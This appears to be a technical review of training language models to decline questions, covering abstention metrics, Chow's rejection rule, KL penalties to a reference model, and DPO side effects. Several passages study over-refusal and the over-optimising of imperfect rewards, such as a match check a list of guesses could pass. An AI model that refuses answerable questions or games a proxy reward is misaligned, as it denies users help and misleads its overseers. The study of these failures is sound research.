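# Penalising divergence from a reference model when training language models to decline questions

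## Models that can decline to answer, and how they are scored

Language models get some factual questions wrong, and they usually word the wrong answers as confidently as the right ones. One remedy is abstention, in which the model declines the question, for example by replying "I don't know". Developers can ask for this in the prompt, attach a filter that withholds low-confidence answers, or train the model to decline. Many training methods penalise the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. Developers hope this penalty will let the model learn to decline without losing answers it used to get right.

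The idea of a machine that can decline to answer is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and related its errors to its rejections. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to modern image classifiers. The user sets a tolerable error level, and the classifier rejects as many images as it must to stay within it. On the ImageNet photo collection, the method guaranteed 2% error (counting a label as right if it was among the top five guesses) with 99.9% probability, while classifying almost 60% of the images.

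Language models may decline to answer for several reasons. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that nobody could answer, requests that would cause harm, and questions the model is too likely to get wrong. Penalties on divergence matter in all these cases, but the scores below concern factual questions with checkable answers.

### Why one score is not enough

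Each question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Three quantities describe the result:

- Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers.
- Precision is the share of its answers that are right. One minus precision is the selective risk.
- Overall correctness is the number of right answers as a share of all questions. It equals coverage times precision.

Any single score computed over all questions has to treat abstentions in some way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer in overall correctness, but the same as a right answer in the rate of wrong answers over all questions. Precision excludes abstentions, so a model can reach 100% on a thousand questions by correctly answering five easy ones and abstaining on the other 995. If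 it answers none, precision and selective risk are both undefined, because each is zero divided by zero.

Suppose three models are given the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 600 right. Model B answers 700 and gets 560 right, and Model C answers 300 and gets 285 right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 600 / 400 / 0 | 560 / 140 / 300 | 285 / 15 / 700 |
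| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Precision | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Selective risk | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Overall correctness | 60% | 56% | 28.5% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 40% | 14% | 1.5% |

Model A has the highest overall correctness and Model C the highest precision. Real models differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model's overall correctness is two points higher, but its precision is about 24%, against about 46% for the newer one.

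Two further scores need information that is not in the table. Over-refusal means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly, so measuring it requires finding out what the model would have answered. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by demanding a best guess after every abstention. The truthful rate is the number of right answers plus the number of refusals of questions labelled unknown, divided by the total number of questions, so it depends on the labels. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the most important metric.

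Both scores can be computed if A, B and C are the same model with three settings of a confidence filter, because A's answers then show what B and C withheld. In that case, B withheld 40 right answers (4% of all questions) and 260 wrong ones, while C withheld 315 right answers and 385 wrong ones. If the 400 questions that A gets wrong are treated as the unknown ones, the truthful rates are 60% for A, 82% for B and 67% for C.

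Zong and colleagues measure how well a model chooses what to decline by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers kept, then subtracting one. Refusing at random scores zero on average. Model B scores 0.58 and Model C 0.44, although C has by far the lower risk. Zong and colleagues also found that an instruction can make a model decline almost every question without further training. When they told Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to say "I don't know" if uncertain, its coverage on a set of questions about obscure facts fell to 0.2%.

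Moving the threshold of a confidence filter produces a series of models like A, B and C. Plotting their selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which in the example passes through 5% risk at 30% coverage, 20% at 70% and 40% at 100%. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) does; a smaller area is better. A model trained to abstain normally gives only one point. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions at 99% precision and another that answers 80% at 90%. The second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%, so the two precisions are not enough to tell which model is better at abstaining. They instead compare risks at matched coverage, adjusting a filter until the filtered model answers as many questions as the trained one.

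### The cost of a wrong answer

Which model someone should prefer depends on what an error costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose λ points and an abstention earn 0. If a candidate answer has probability u of being right, answering earns on average

u − λ(1 − u) = (1 + λ)u − λ.

This is positive exactly when u > λ/(1 + λ), so the threshold is 1/2 when λ = 1 and 4/5 when λ = 4. The result is Chow's rule in different units. In the older form, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates, an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the system should reject when its most probable answer has probability 1 − c or less. Setting c = 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above.

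With λ = 0 the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), the research paper behind the OpenAI article, proves more generally that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Kalai and colleagues propose that examiners announce a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points per error. This penalty comes from solving the threshold formula for λ, so a target of 0.9 implies a penalty of 9.

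Applied to the three models, the rule gives these totals:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 200 | −1,000 |
| Model B | 560 | 420 | 0 |
| Model C | 285 | 270 | 225 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three models scores highest in one column. The values of λ at which the best model changes follow from Chow's threshold, if A, B and C are again one model behind a filter. Going from C to B means answering 400 more questions, 275 of them correctly (69%), which raises the score as long as λ is below 2.2. Going from B to A adds 300 answers, only 40 of them correct, which raises the score only if λ is below about 0.15. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes the score, up to a scale factor, as coverage times the difference between precision and threshold. Model B scores zero at λ = 4 because its precision is exactly 80%, the same as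 the threshold. Above λ = 19, refusing every question scores higher than even Model C.

A benchmark's scoring rule fixes λ, whether or not its designers think of it that way. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so λ = 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AA-Omniscience* that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth of the 36 they tested, although every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. By November 2026 the leading models scored far above 0, but which model ranked first still depended on the score used. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* then listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score, Claude Fable 5.1 first on overall correctness, and Gemini 4 Argon first on hallucination rate. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers divided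 by all responses that are not fully correct, which differs from selective risk. Model B would have a hallucination rate of 32% by that definition and 14% by Zhang and colleagues' definition, with a selective risk of 20%.

The truthful rate also implies a value of λ. In the worked example, it equals the λ = 1 total plus a constant 400, divided by 1,000, so it ranks the models in the same order as the λ = 1 total. It is a poor guide for anyone who thinks an error should lose four times as many points as a correct answer earns.

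Kalai and colleagues conclude that if the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, no single model is best, except one that is always right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that training with one fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk. A claim that a loss term improves an abstaining model therefore means little unless it is accompanied by coverage and precision figures.

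### Building data for abstention

To teach a model to decline what it does not know, a developer first needs a list of what it does not know. Cheng and colleagues built one for Llama-2-7b-chat, an earlier chat model from Meta, out of TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions. The procedure ran as follows:

1. They sampled ten responses from the model for each question.
2. They marked a response as right if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.
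3. They labelled a question known if all ten responses were right, and unknown otherwise.
4. For a known question, the training target was one of the model's own right responses. For an unknown one, it was a fixed sentence of refusal.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on such examples raises the probability of each word in the target. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method of this kind, uses only the standard fine-tuning loss, so its objective contains no reference model.

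Cheng and colleagues also built preference pairs, in which each question has a chosen and a rejected response. They fine-tuned the model on half the data and sampled fresh responses from it on the other half. For known questions they chose a right answer over the refusal, and for unknown questions they chose the refusal over a wrong answer. Unlike the supervised examples, the pairs therefore include explicit cases in which refusing is the mistake. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs like these with a loss that compares the new model's probabilities with those of the reference model.

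The ten-out-of-ten criterion is so strict that it labels a question unknown even if the model got it right nine times, though declining at 90% confidence makes sense only if λ is at least 9. A question that the model has a 95% chance of getting right on each sample has only a 60% chance of passing all ten. On their TriviaQA test set, 55% of questions were labelled unknown. The criterion also biases the truthful rate towards refusal, because on a question labelled unknown a refusal always counts as truthful, while an attempt counts only if it is right. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) evaluates models against looser labels, which depend only on whether the initial model answered the question correctly.

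Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels for which questions to decline. The model generates its own responses during training, and each receives a reward, such as +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

### Why developers hold the model near a reference

As Zhang and colleagues note, labels of this sort are tied to the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that was sampled to produce them. Training then changes the model and can make it worse in two ways. Some right answers may become wrong, which lowers precision if coverage stays the same. The model may also start refusing questions it would have got right, because it has seen the refusal sentence as the correct reply to thousands of unrelated questions. Coverage then drops with little or no gain in precision, and overall correctness drops too.

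Two studies suggest that training a model to decline questions can reduce how many it answers correctly. Cheng and colleagues found that supervised training made their model refuse too many questions it could answer, and An and Xu report that R-Tuning on one dataset cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 68.4% to 26.3%. These results are at best indirect evidence for a reference term, since neither comparison is between training with and without one.

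The usual safeguard treats a model as a probability distribution over responses. The policy, written π_θ, is the model in training, with adjustable weights θ. The reference model, π_ref, is a copy of an earlier model, usually with frozen weights. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are on a question x:

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · ln[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. An and Xu, like many who use reinforcement learning, subtract β times this sum from the objective that training maximises, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The formula does not take correctness into account, so the penalty is the same whether the policy stops giving a wrong answer or an equally probable right one.

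The divergence is not symmetric. KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses, usually goes by the name of reverse KL. Forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π_θ), an average over the reference model's responses. (The names are not uniform: Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, call KL(π_ref‖π_θ) the reverse.) A case with two outcomes shows the difference. Suppose the reference answers a question with probability 0.9 and declines with probability 0.1, and training has brought the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. Then

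reverse KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

forward KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

If training continues until the policy answers only 1% of the time, forward KL becomes the larger of the two, at about 3.82 compared with 2.22 for reverse KL. Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so answers have a weight of only 0.01, whereas forward KL gives them the reference model's weight of 0.9.

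## What the penalty does to the choice between answering and declining

Reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty trains the policy to maximise, on each question x,

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y, and the average is over the policy's own responses. The policy that best balances the two terms has an exact formula, and most theoretical predictions about answering and declining follow from it. Direct preference optimisation starts from the same formula.

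### The policy that maximises the objective

Suppose for the moment that the policy can be any distribution over responses. The best one is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this by measuring how far an arbitrary policy π lies from π*. Leaving out x, and putting the formula for π* into the definition of the divergence,

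KL(π‖π*) = ln Z − E[r]/β + KL(π‖π_ref).

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, β · ln Z is the same for every policy, and the divergence from π* is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. So the objective is largest only at π*. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

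*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier and writes it in logarithms: ln π*(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. The optimum adds r(y)/β to the reference model's log-probability for each response, then shifts them all by the same amount. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

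For any two responses the constant cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β].

If y₁ and y₂ earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. If y₁ earns more, its odds against y₂ rise, and they rise more when β is small. The main theoretical argument for the penalty is that training makes wrong answers less likely while preserving the reference model's grammar, phrasing and format, which the reward does not measure.

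Without the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves those habits. Dymetman considers a grader that gives 1 to valid outputs and 0 to the rest. A policy that always produces one particular valid output then scores as well as one that keeps all the reference model's variety. As the penalty shrinks towards zero but stays positive, π* approaches the reference model conditioned on its output being valid, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

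In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives a more general reason for regularising. The reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, and training can over-optimise it. Rewards for factual questions have this weakness too. For example, the text-matching check that Cheng and colleagues used would pass a response that listed a dozen candidate answers if one of them was right.

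A real network cannot represent every distribution, so by the rearranged equation its best policy is the one it can represent with the smallest reverse KL from π*. Dymetman argues that a small β can then narrow the policy drastically, and compares candidate policies in a toy case with five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate is valid 93% of the time and nearly reproduces the filtered model. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With Dymetman's probabilities, the second candidate scores higher when β is below about 0.064. A very weak penalty may therefore fail to preserve the variety of outputs, which was the reason for using a penalty.

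### A question seen in training

Suppose the reference model answers a training question correctly with probability 0.05, answers wrongly with probability 0.85 and abstains with probability 0.10. The rewards are +1, −1 and 0, so λ = 1, and β = 0.5. The exponential factors are e² ≈ 7.39 for the correct answer, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for wrong ones and 1 for abstention. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.369, 0.115 and 0.100, which sum to Z ≈ 0.584. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.63, 0.20 and 0.17.

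The correct answer has gone from the least likely outcome to the most likely. If the 0.85 consisted of 0.60 for one wrong answer and 0.25 for another, these would end at about 0.14 and 0.06, still in the ratio 2.4 to 1. Other values of β give the following optima:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5.0% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| β = 2 | 11.8% | 73.9% | 14.3% |
| β = 1 | 24.8% | 57.0% | 18.2% |
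| β = 0.5 | 63.2% | 19.7% | 17.1% |
| β = 0.25 | 95.9% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

Abstention never becomes the main outcome. Its share grows at first as wrong answers become less likely, then shrinks as the correct answer becomes more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β → 0, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model supports. On a training question, the model therefore learns the answer rather than learning to decline.

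The size of this effect depends on how likely the correct answer is under the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* also points out that a language model usually gives every possible next token some probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. Suppose the reference model gave the correct answer a probability of one in a million, wrong answers 0.90 and abstention 0.10. At β = 0.5, the optimum would be wrong 55% of the time and abstain 45% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would abstain 82% of the time and answer correctly 18% of the time. Abstention is the best available response only when the model practically cannot reach the correct answer.

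The direction of the divergence also matters. If the penalty is β times forward KL, the optimum is β · π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives both this solution and the reverse-KL one. Equally rewarded responses again keep their relative odds, but because this solution has no exponential, raising the error penalty reduces wrong answers much less than it does under reverse KL. In the worked question with β = 0.5, raising λ from 1 to 9 cuts wrong answers from 21% to about 4% under forward KL, and from 20% to about three in a hundred million under reverse KL.

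Training approaches such an optimum through many small updates and may never reach it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, analyse one such update with the same mathematics. They train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They approximate the policy after a small step as the policy before it, multiplied by exp(η · r) and rescaled. In this formula, the current policy replaces the reference model, and the effective step size η replaces 1/β.

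Several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so their theorem is about totals. Let M(y) be the total probability, before the update, of all the reasoning paths that end in answer y, and M′(y) the total afterwards. Assume that every path to the correct answer y* earns at least a, and that every path to some wrong answer ȳ earns at most b, with a > b. Then

M′(y*)/M′(ȳ) ≥ exp(η(a − b)) · M(y*)/M(ȳ).

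The proof replaces each reward on the way to y* with its lower bound a, and each reward on the way to ȳ with its upper bound b. With rewards of +1 and −1, the gap a − b is 2, so setting η = 2 multiplies the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by at least e⁴, or about 55. At the optimum for β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of exactly e⁴.

Under this approximation, a path with zero probability stays at zero. The update can make a correct answer more likely if the model already produced it occasionally, but cannot add a new one. Guo and colleagues describe their result as a local account of one idealised step, not an exact description of GRPO training. In their experiments, rewarding well-judged statements of confidence barely changed accuracy, which went from 34.5% to 35.8%, but reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049. This is consistent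 with training reweighting existing responses, but it is only indirect evidence about the reference term, because the experiments compare a trained model with an untrained one.

### A question the model has not seen

This arithmetic depends on a grader. During training, the reward identifies the correct response, and the factor exp(r/β) multiplies the probability of that response alone. On a new question there is no such reward, so a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 has no way to single it out. A rule about when to answer, based on the model's own uncertainty, can carry over from training.

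Che and colleagues represent such a rule as a gate. On a question where the model's answer has a chance q of being right, the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The gate logit v is the log-odds that it answers instead of abstaining, and v₀ is its value in the reference model. As before, answering earns (1 + λ)q − λ on average, here written m(q), and abstaining earns 0. If the content of the answers stays as it was in the reference model, the divergence between the two models is just the divergence between their gates. Che and colleagues show that the slope of the objective with respect to v is then

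σ′(v) · [m(q) − β(v − v₀)].

The factor σ′(v) is always positive, so the objective peaks where the bracket is zero:

v* = v₀ + m(q)/β.

This is the earlier optimum written in logarithmic form for two options, "answer" with an expected reward of m(q) and "abstain" with a reward of 0.

The results for the question in the previous example are very different if the model has not trained on it. The reference model answers it with probability 0.90, so v₀ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Only 5.6% of those answers are right, so m(q) ≈ −0.89. With β = 0.5, the best gate logit is 2.20 − 1.78 ≈ 0.42, and the model still answers 60% of the time. It is right 3% of the time, wrong 57% and abstains 40%, whereas the optimum for the same question in training was 63% right, 20% wrong and 17% abstaining. Performance on the training questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model has learned to abstain.

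A model that always takes the more probable option answers when v* is above zero, which means when m(q) > −βv₀. Writing out m(q) and solving for q gives

q > λ/(1 + λ) − βv₀/(1 + λ).

The first term on the right is Chow's threshold, and the second is a shift caused by the penalty. Che and colleagues do not state the threshold in this form, but it follows from their formula for v* by one line of algebra. Like that formula, it holds if training can set the gate freely for each question. They state that the decision agrees with Chow's rule except in a band around the threshold, whose width is proportional to β.

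Suppose λ = 1 and v₀ = 2, which corresponds to a reference model that answers 88% of the time. The right threshold for answering is 0.5. With β = 0.1 it falls to 0.4. With β = 0.5 it falls to 0, so the model answers every question it has any chance of getting right, and the strong penalty preserves the reference model's tendency to guess. The effect is similar but more gradual if the model samples its decision rather than taking the more probable option. On a question with q = 0.1, it answers 0.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 60% of the time with β = 0.5.

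To see the effect on the usual scores, imagine a test in which q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model that takes the more probable option:

| | Threshold | Coverage | Precision | Overall correctness | Points per 100 questions (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β close to 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 25 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% | 70% | 42% | 24 |
| β = 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

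Raising the penalty weight β increases coverage and overall correctness but lowers precision. Overall correctness alone is a poor way to compare penalties, because it is highest under the strongest penalty, which loses everything the model could have gained by abstaining. The moderate penalty loses very little, because answering and declining are worth almost the same on the extra questions the model answers.

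The size of the shift depends on β, the error penalty λ and v₀. It grows with β, for which Che and colleagues give a typical range of 0.001 to 0.05 when the reward uses the units of the scoring rule. With λ = 1 and v₀ = 2, the threshold would then lie between 0.499 and 0.45, close to the intended 0.5. The shift shrinks as λ grows. With v₀ still at 2 and β = 0.5, the threshold drops by 0.5 at λ = 1 but by only 0.2 at λ = 4, from 0.8 to 0.6.

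The third quantity, v₀, can have either sign. If the reference model mostly declines, with v₀ = −2, then λ = 1 and β = 0.1 give a threshold of 0.6, and the penalty preserves over-refusal. The wording of the prompt can change v₀ considerably. Che and colleagues tested Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on questions it was able to answer. It answered 91% of them when the prompt did not mention abstaining, but only 51% when the prompt offered that option. If the decision to answer is treated as a single gate, these rates correspond to logits of about 2.3 and 0. With the second prompt, the penalty would barely move the threshold.

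### Shared parameters and drifting answers

In a simulation with one free gate per question, Che and colleagues confirmed that a weak penalty does little harm. At β = 0.001 and λ = 4.5, the final policy matched Chow's rule at every point they evaluated and answered 25.9% of questions, the same share as the ideal policy.

However, language models do not have one free gate per question. To first order, an update on one question moves the log-odds on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, a fact that Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) use in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, with a reward of b for "I don't know", r for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. With free gates, the model would keep answering each problem on which its success rate exceeded b/r.

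The outcome instead depended heavily on the average success rate, which was 70% at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov define collapse as answering at most 20% of held-out problems. No run collapsed if the average success rate exceeded b/r, and every run collapsed when they raised the payoff for declining far enough. These runs varied the payoffs and not the reference term, so they are indirect evidence here, but they count against applying the threshold formula question by question. Che and colleagues prove that shared parameters can even lead a model to refuse everything despite the penalty.

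The formula also assumes that the answers themselves do not change. Che and colleagues split the divergence for whole responses into three parts: the divergence between the gates, the divergence K_ans between the new and old answers, and the divergence K_abs between the new and old refusals. The last two count in proportion to how often the model answers and how often it declines. The optimum then becomes

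v* = v₀ + m(q)/β − (K_ans − K_abs),

and the threshold rises by β(K_ans − K_abs)/(1 + λ). A model that declines avoids paying for the changes in its answers. With v₀ = 2, a difference of 2 between K_ans and K_abs cancels the downward shift exactly, and a larger one pushes the threshold above Chow's, so that the penalty encourages over-refusal.

K_ans is probably the larger of the two in most cases. A refusal can be a single stock sentence, while an answer with written reasoning may run to hundreds of tokens, each of which can add a little divergence. Guo and colleagues measured the divergence token by token after their confidence training. The confidence digit had changed far more than an ordinary reasoning token, but most of the total divergence came from the reasoning because it was so much longer. They were not training refusals, so this supports the argument only by analogy.

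### When the reference model never declines

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward. This becomes a practical problem if developers add a special token for abstention. *I Don't Know* (2024), for example, adds one to the vocabulary and randomly initialises its embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network. A reference model that lacks the token gives it zero probability. Reverse KL then involves the logarithm of a number divided by zero, so the penalty is infinite for any policy that gives the token a nonzero probability.

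Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, avoid this by leaving the abstention token out of the divergence. At each position, they divide the policy's probabilities for all the other tokens by the probability of not abstaining, so that they sum to one, and compare the result with the reference model. They apply the penalty only to responses that the model completes, so abstaining incurs none. A correct response earns 1, a wrong one 0, and abstention a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The best policy abstains whenever the expected value of continuing falls below the abstention reward, even partway through a response.

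An abstention reward of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 and one of 0.8 to λ = 4, because the reward is the threshold in Chow's rule. The earlier tendency to guess no longer matters, since v₀ does not enter the calculation, but the penalty now applies only to answering. If a policy decides before writing anything, and its completed answers diverge from the reference model by D, it should answer when q − βD exceeds the abstention reward. With a reward of 0.5, β = 0.1 and D = 2, the threshold for q is 0.7 instead of 0.5. Leaving abstention out of the divergence removes the bias towards guessing but can introduce one towards refusal. The experiments by Davidov and colleagues don't measure this effect, because they leave the language model unchanged, set β to zero and train only a small network that estimates the chance of success.

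Developers can also give the new token a reasonable probability from the start. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) does this by adding ln(ψ′/ψ) to the token's logit, the score from which the model computes its probability, where ψ is the old starting probability and ψ′ the desired one. In a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens, raising one token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.1 means adding about 9.2 to its logit. The paper uses this adjustment with a different training loss. Developers using a divergence penalty would have to apply it to both the reference model and the policy for it to help.

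A token with probability 0.1 gives v₀ ≈ 2.2, while one with probability 0.00001 gives v₀ ≈ 11.5. For the second token, with λ = 1, the shifted threshold reaches zero at a β of only about 0.09.

Ordinary refusal sentences can cause a milder version of the same problem. If the reference model declines one question in a thousand, v₀ is about 6.9, and with λ = 1 and β = 0.1 the threshold is roughly 0.15. Developers usually use a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. Whether the fine-tuning included refusals may therefore affect the final abstention rate as much as β does.

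## How direct preference optimisation uses the reference model

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the reference model only for the probabilities it assigns to the two responses in each pair, and has no explicit divergence penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the formula for the optimal policy in the previous section.

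### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x).

Computing the normalising constant Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which a judge prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Z depends on the question but not on the response, so both rewards contain the same term β · ln Z(x), and it cancels in the subtraction. Putting the policy in training in place of π*, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed preference, gives the loss for one pair:

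L = −ln σ(β · [ln(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − ln(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]).

For abstention pairs, write a for "I don't know", c for a correct answer and w for a wrong one. On a known question the loss is

L = −ln σ(β · [ln(π_θ(c|x)/π_ref(c|x)) − ln(π_θ(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))]).

and on an unknown question it is

L = −ln σ(β · [ln(π_θ(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − ln(π_θ(w|x)/π_ref(w|x))]).

A shorter notation helps from here on. Let Δ_θ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and Δ_ref the same margin for the reference model. Both are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The loss is then −ln σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), and its gradient is

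−β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) · ∇Δ_θ.

The middle factor is the weight of the pair. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair starts with a weight of 1/2. The weight shrinks towards zero as the policy's margin rises above the reference model's.

The equivalence with reinforcement learning depends on the preferences being noisy. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, judges under the Bradley-Terry model pick the correct answer σ(1) ≈ 73% of the time. Fitting that rate would raise the margin by exactly 1/β, as in the previous section. Abstention data, however, usually come from a labelling rule that always prefers the correct answer. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that deterministic preferences fit this model only if the reward is unbounded. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so training stops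 when the gradient becomes small or the data run out, without the policy having reached an optimum.

The error penalty λ also disappears from the loss. A preference pair records that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but not by how much, so λ = 1 and λ = 9 give the same loss on the same pairs. The developer's attitude to risk affects training only through the rule that decides which questions count as unknown.

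### Probability that leaves both responses

The loss depends on a difference of two log-ratios. If the chosen and the rejected response both lose the same amount of log-probability, the difference doesn't change and neither does the loss. Take an unknown question and two policies that training might produce:

| | Abstains | Gives the rejected wrong answer | Any other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
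| Policy 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Policy 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |

Both policies make abstention five times as likely as the wrong answer, so they have the same loss for every β. Policy 1 abstains half the time. Policy 2 almost never abstains, and has moved nearly all its probability to responses outside the pair, which might be other wrong answers or garbled refusals. The reverse KL from the reference model is 0.74 for Policy 1. For Policy 2 it is 1.17 if the other responses keep their relative odds, and about 13.7 if all their probability goes to a single response that the reference model produces one time in a million.

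More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyses DPO with infinitely many pairs and finds that the loss constrains the policy only on responses that the data can contain. Song and colleagues prove a stronger result with three responses, the third of which the reference model never produces. Suppose DPO learns the rewards of the first two almost perfectly, but underestimates each by a small amount e. Each then gets its optimal probability times exp(−e/β), and the third response gets the rest, which is 39% when e = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The reverse KL is infinite because the reference model gives the third response zero probability.

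With a real language model the divergence would be large instead of infinite. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it measures the divergence on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues show that if rewards lie between −R and R, the optimal policy for reinforcement learning has a reverse KL of at most 2R/β. This limit is loose (20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1), but DPO has no such limit. After DPO on a summarisation task, they measured a reverse KL of about 45 nats for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69 for one with 2.8 billion. Adding a penalty computed on fresh samples reduced these to 27 and 49.

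In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-likelihood over its test set fell for both. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement", and they produced it with a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

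Their explanation is that a network represents similar responses with similar vectors, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely also makes a similar chosen response less likely. The responses that gain the most probability have vectors aligned with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. Subtracting the vectors for "No" and "Never" largely cancels what the two words have in common, so the difference can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

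DPO can also reduce refusals when it is used to train a model to refuse. Razin and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall.

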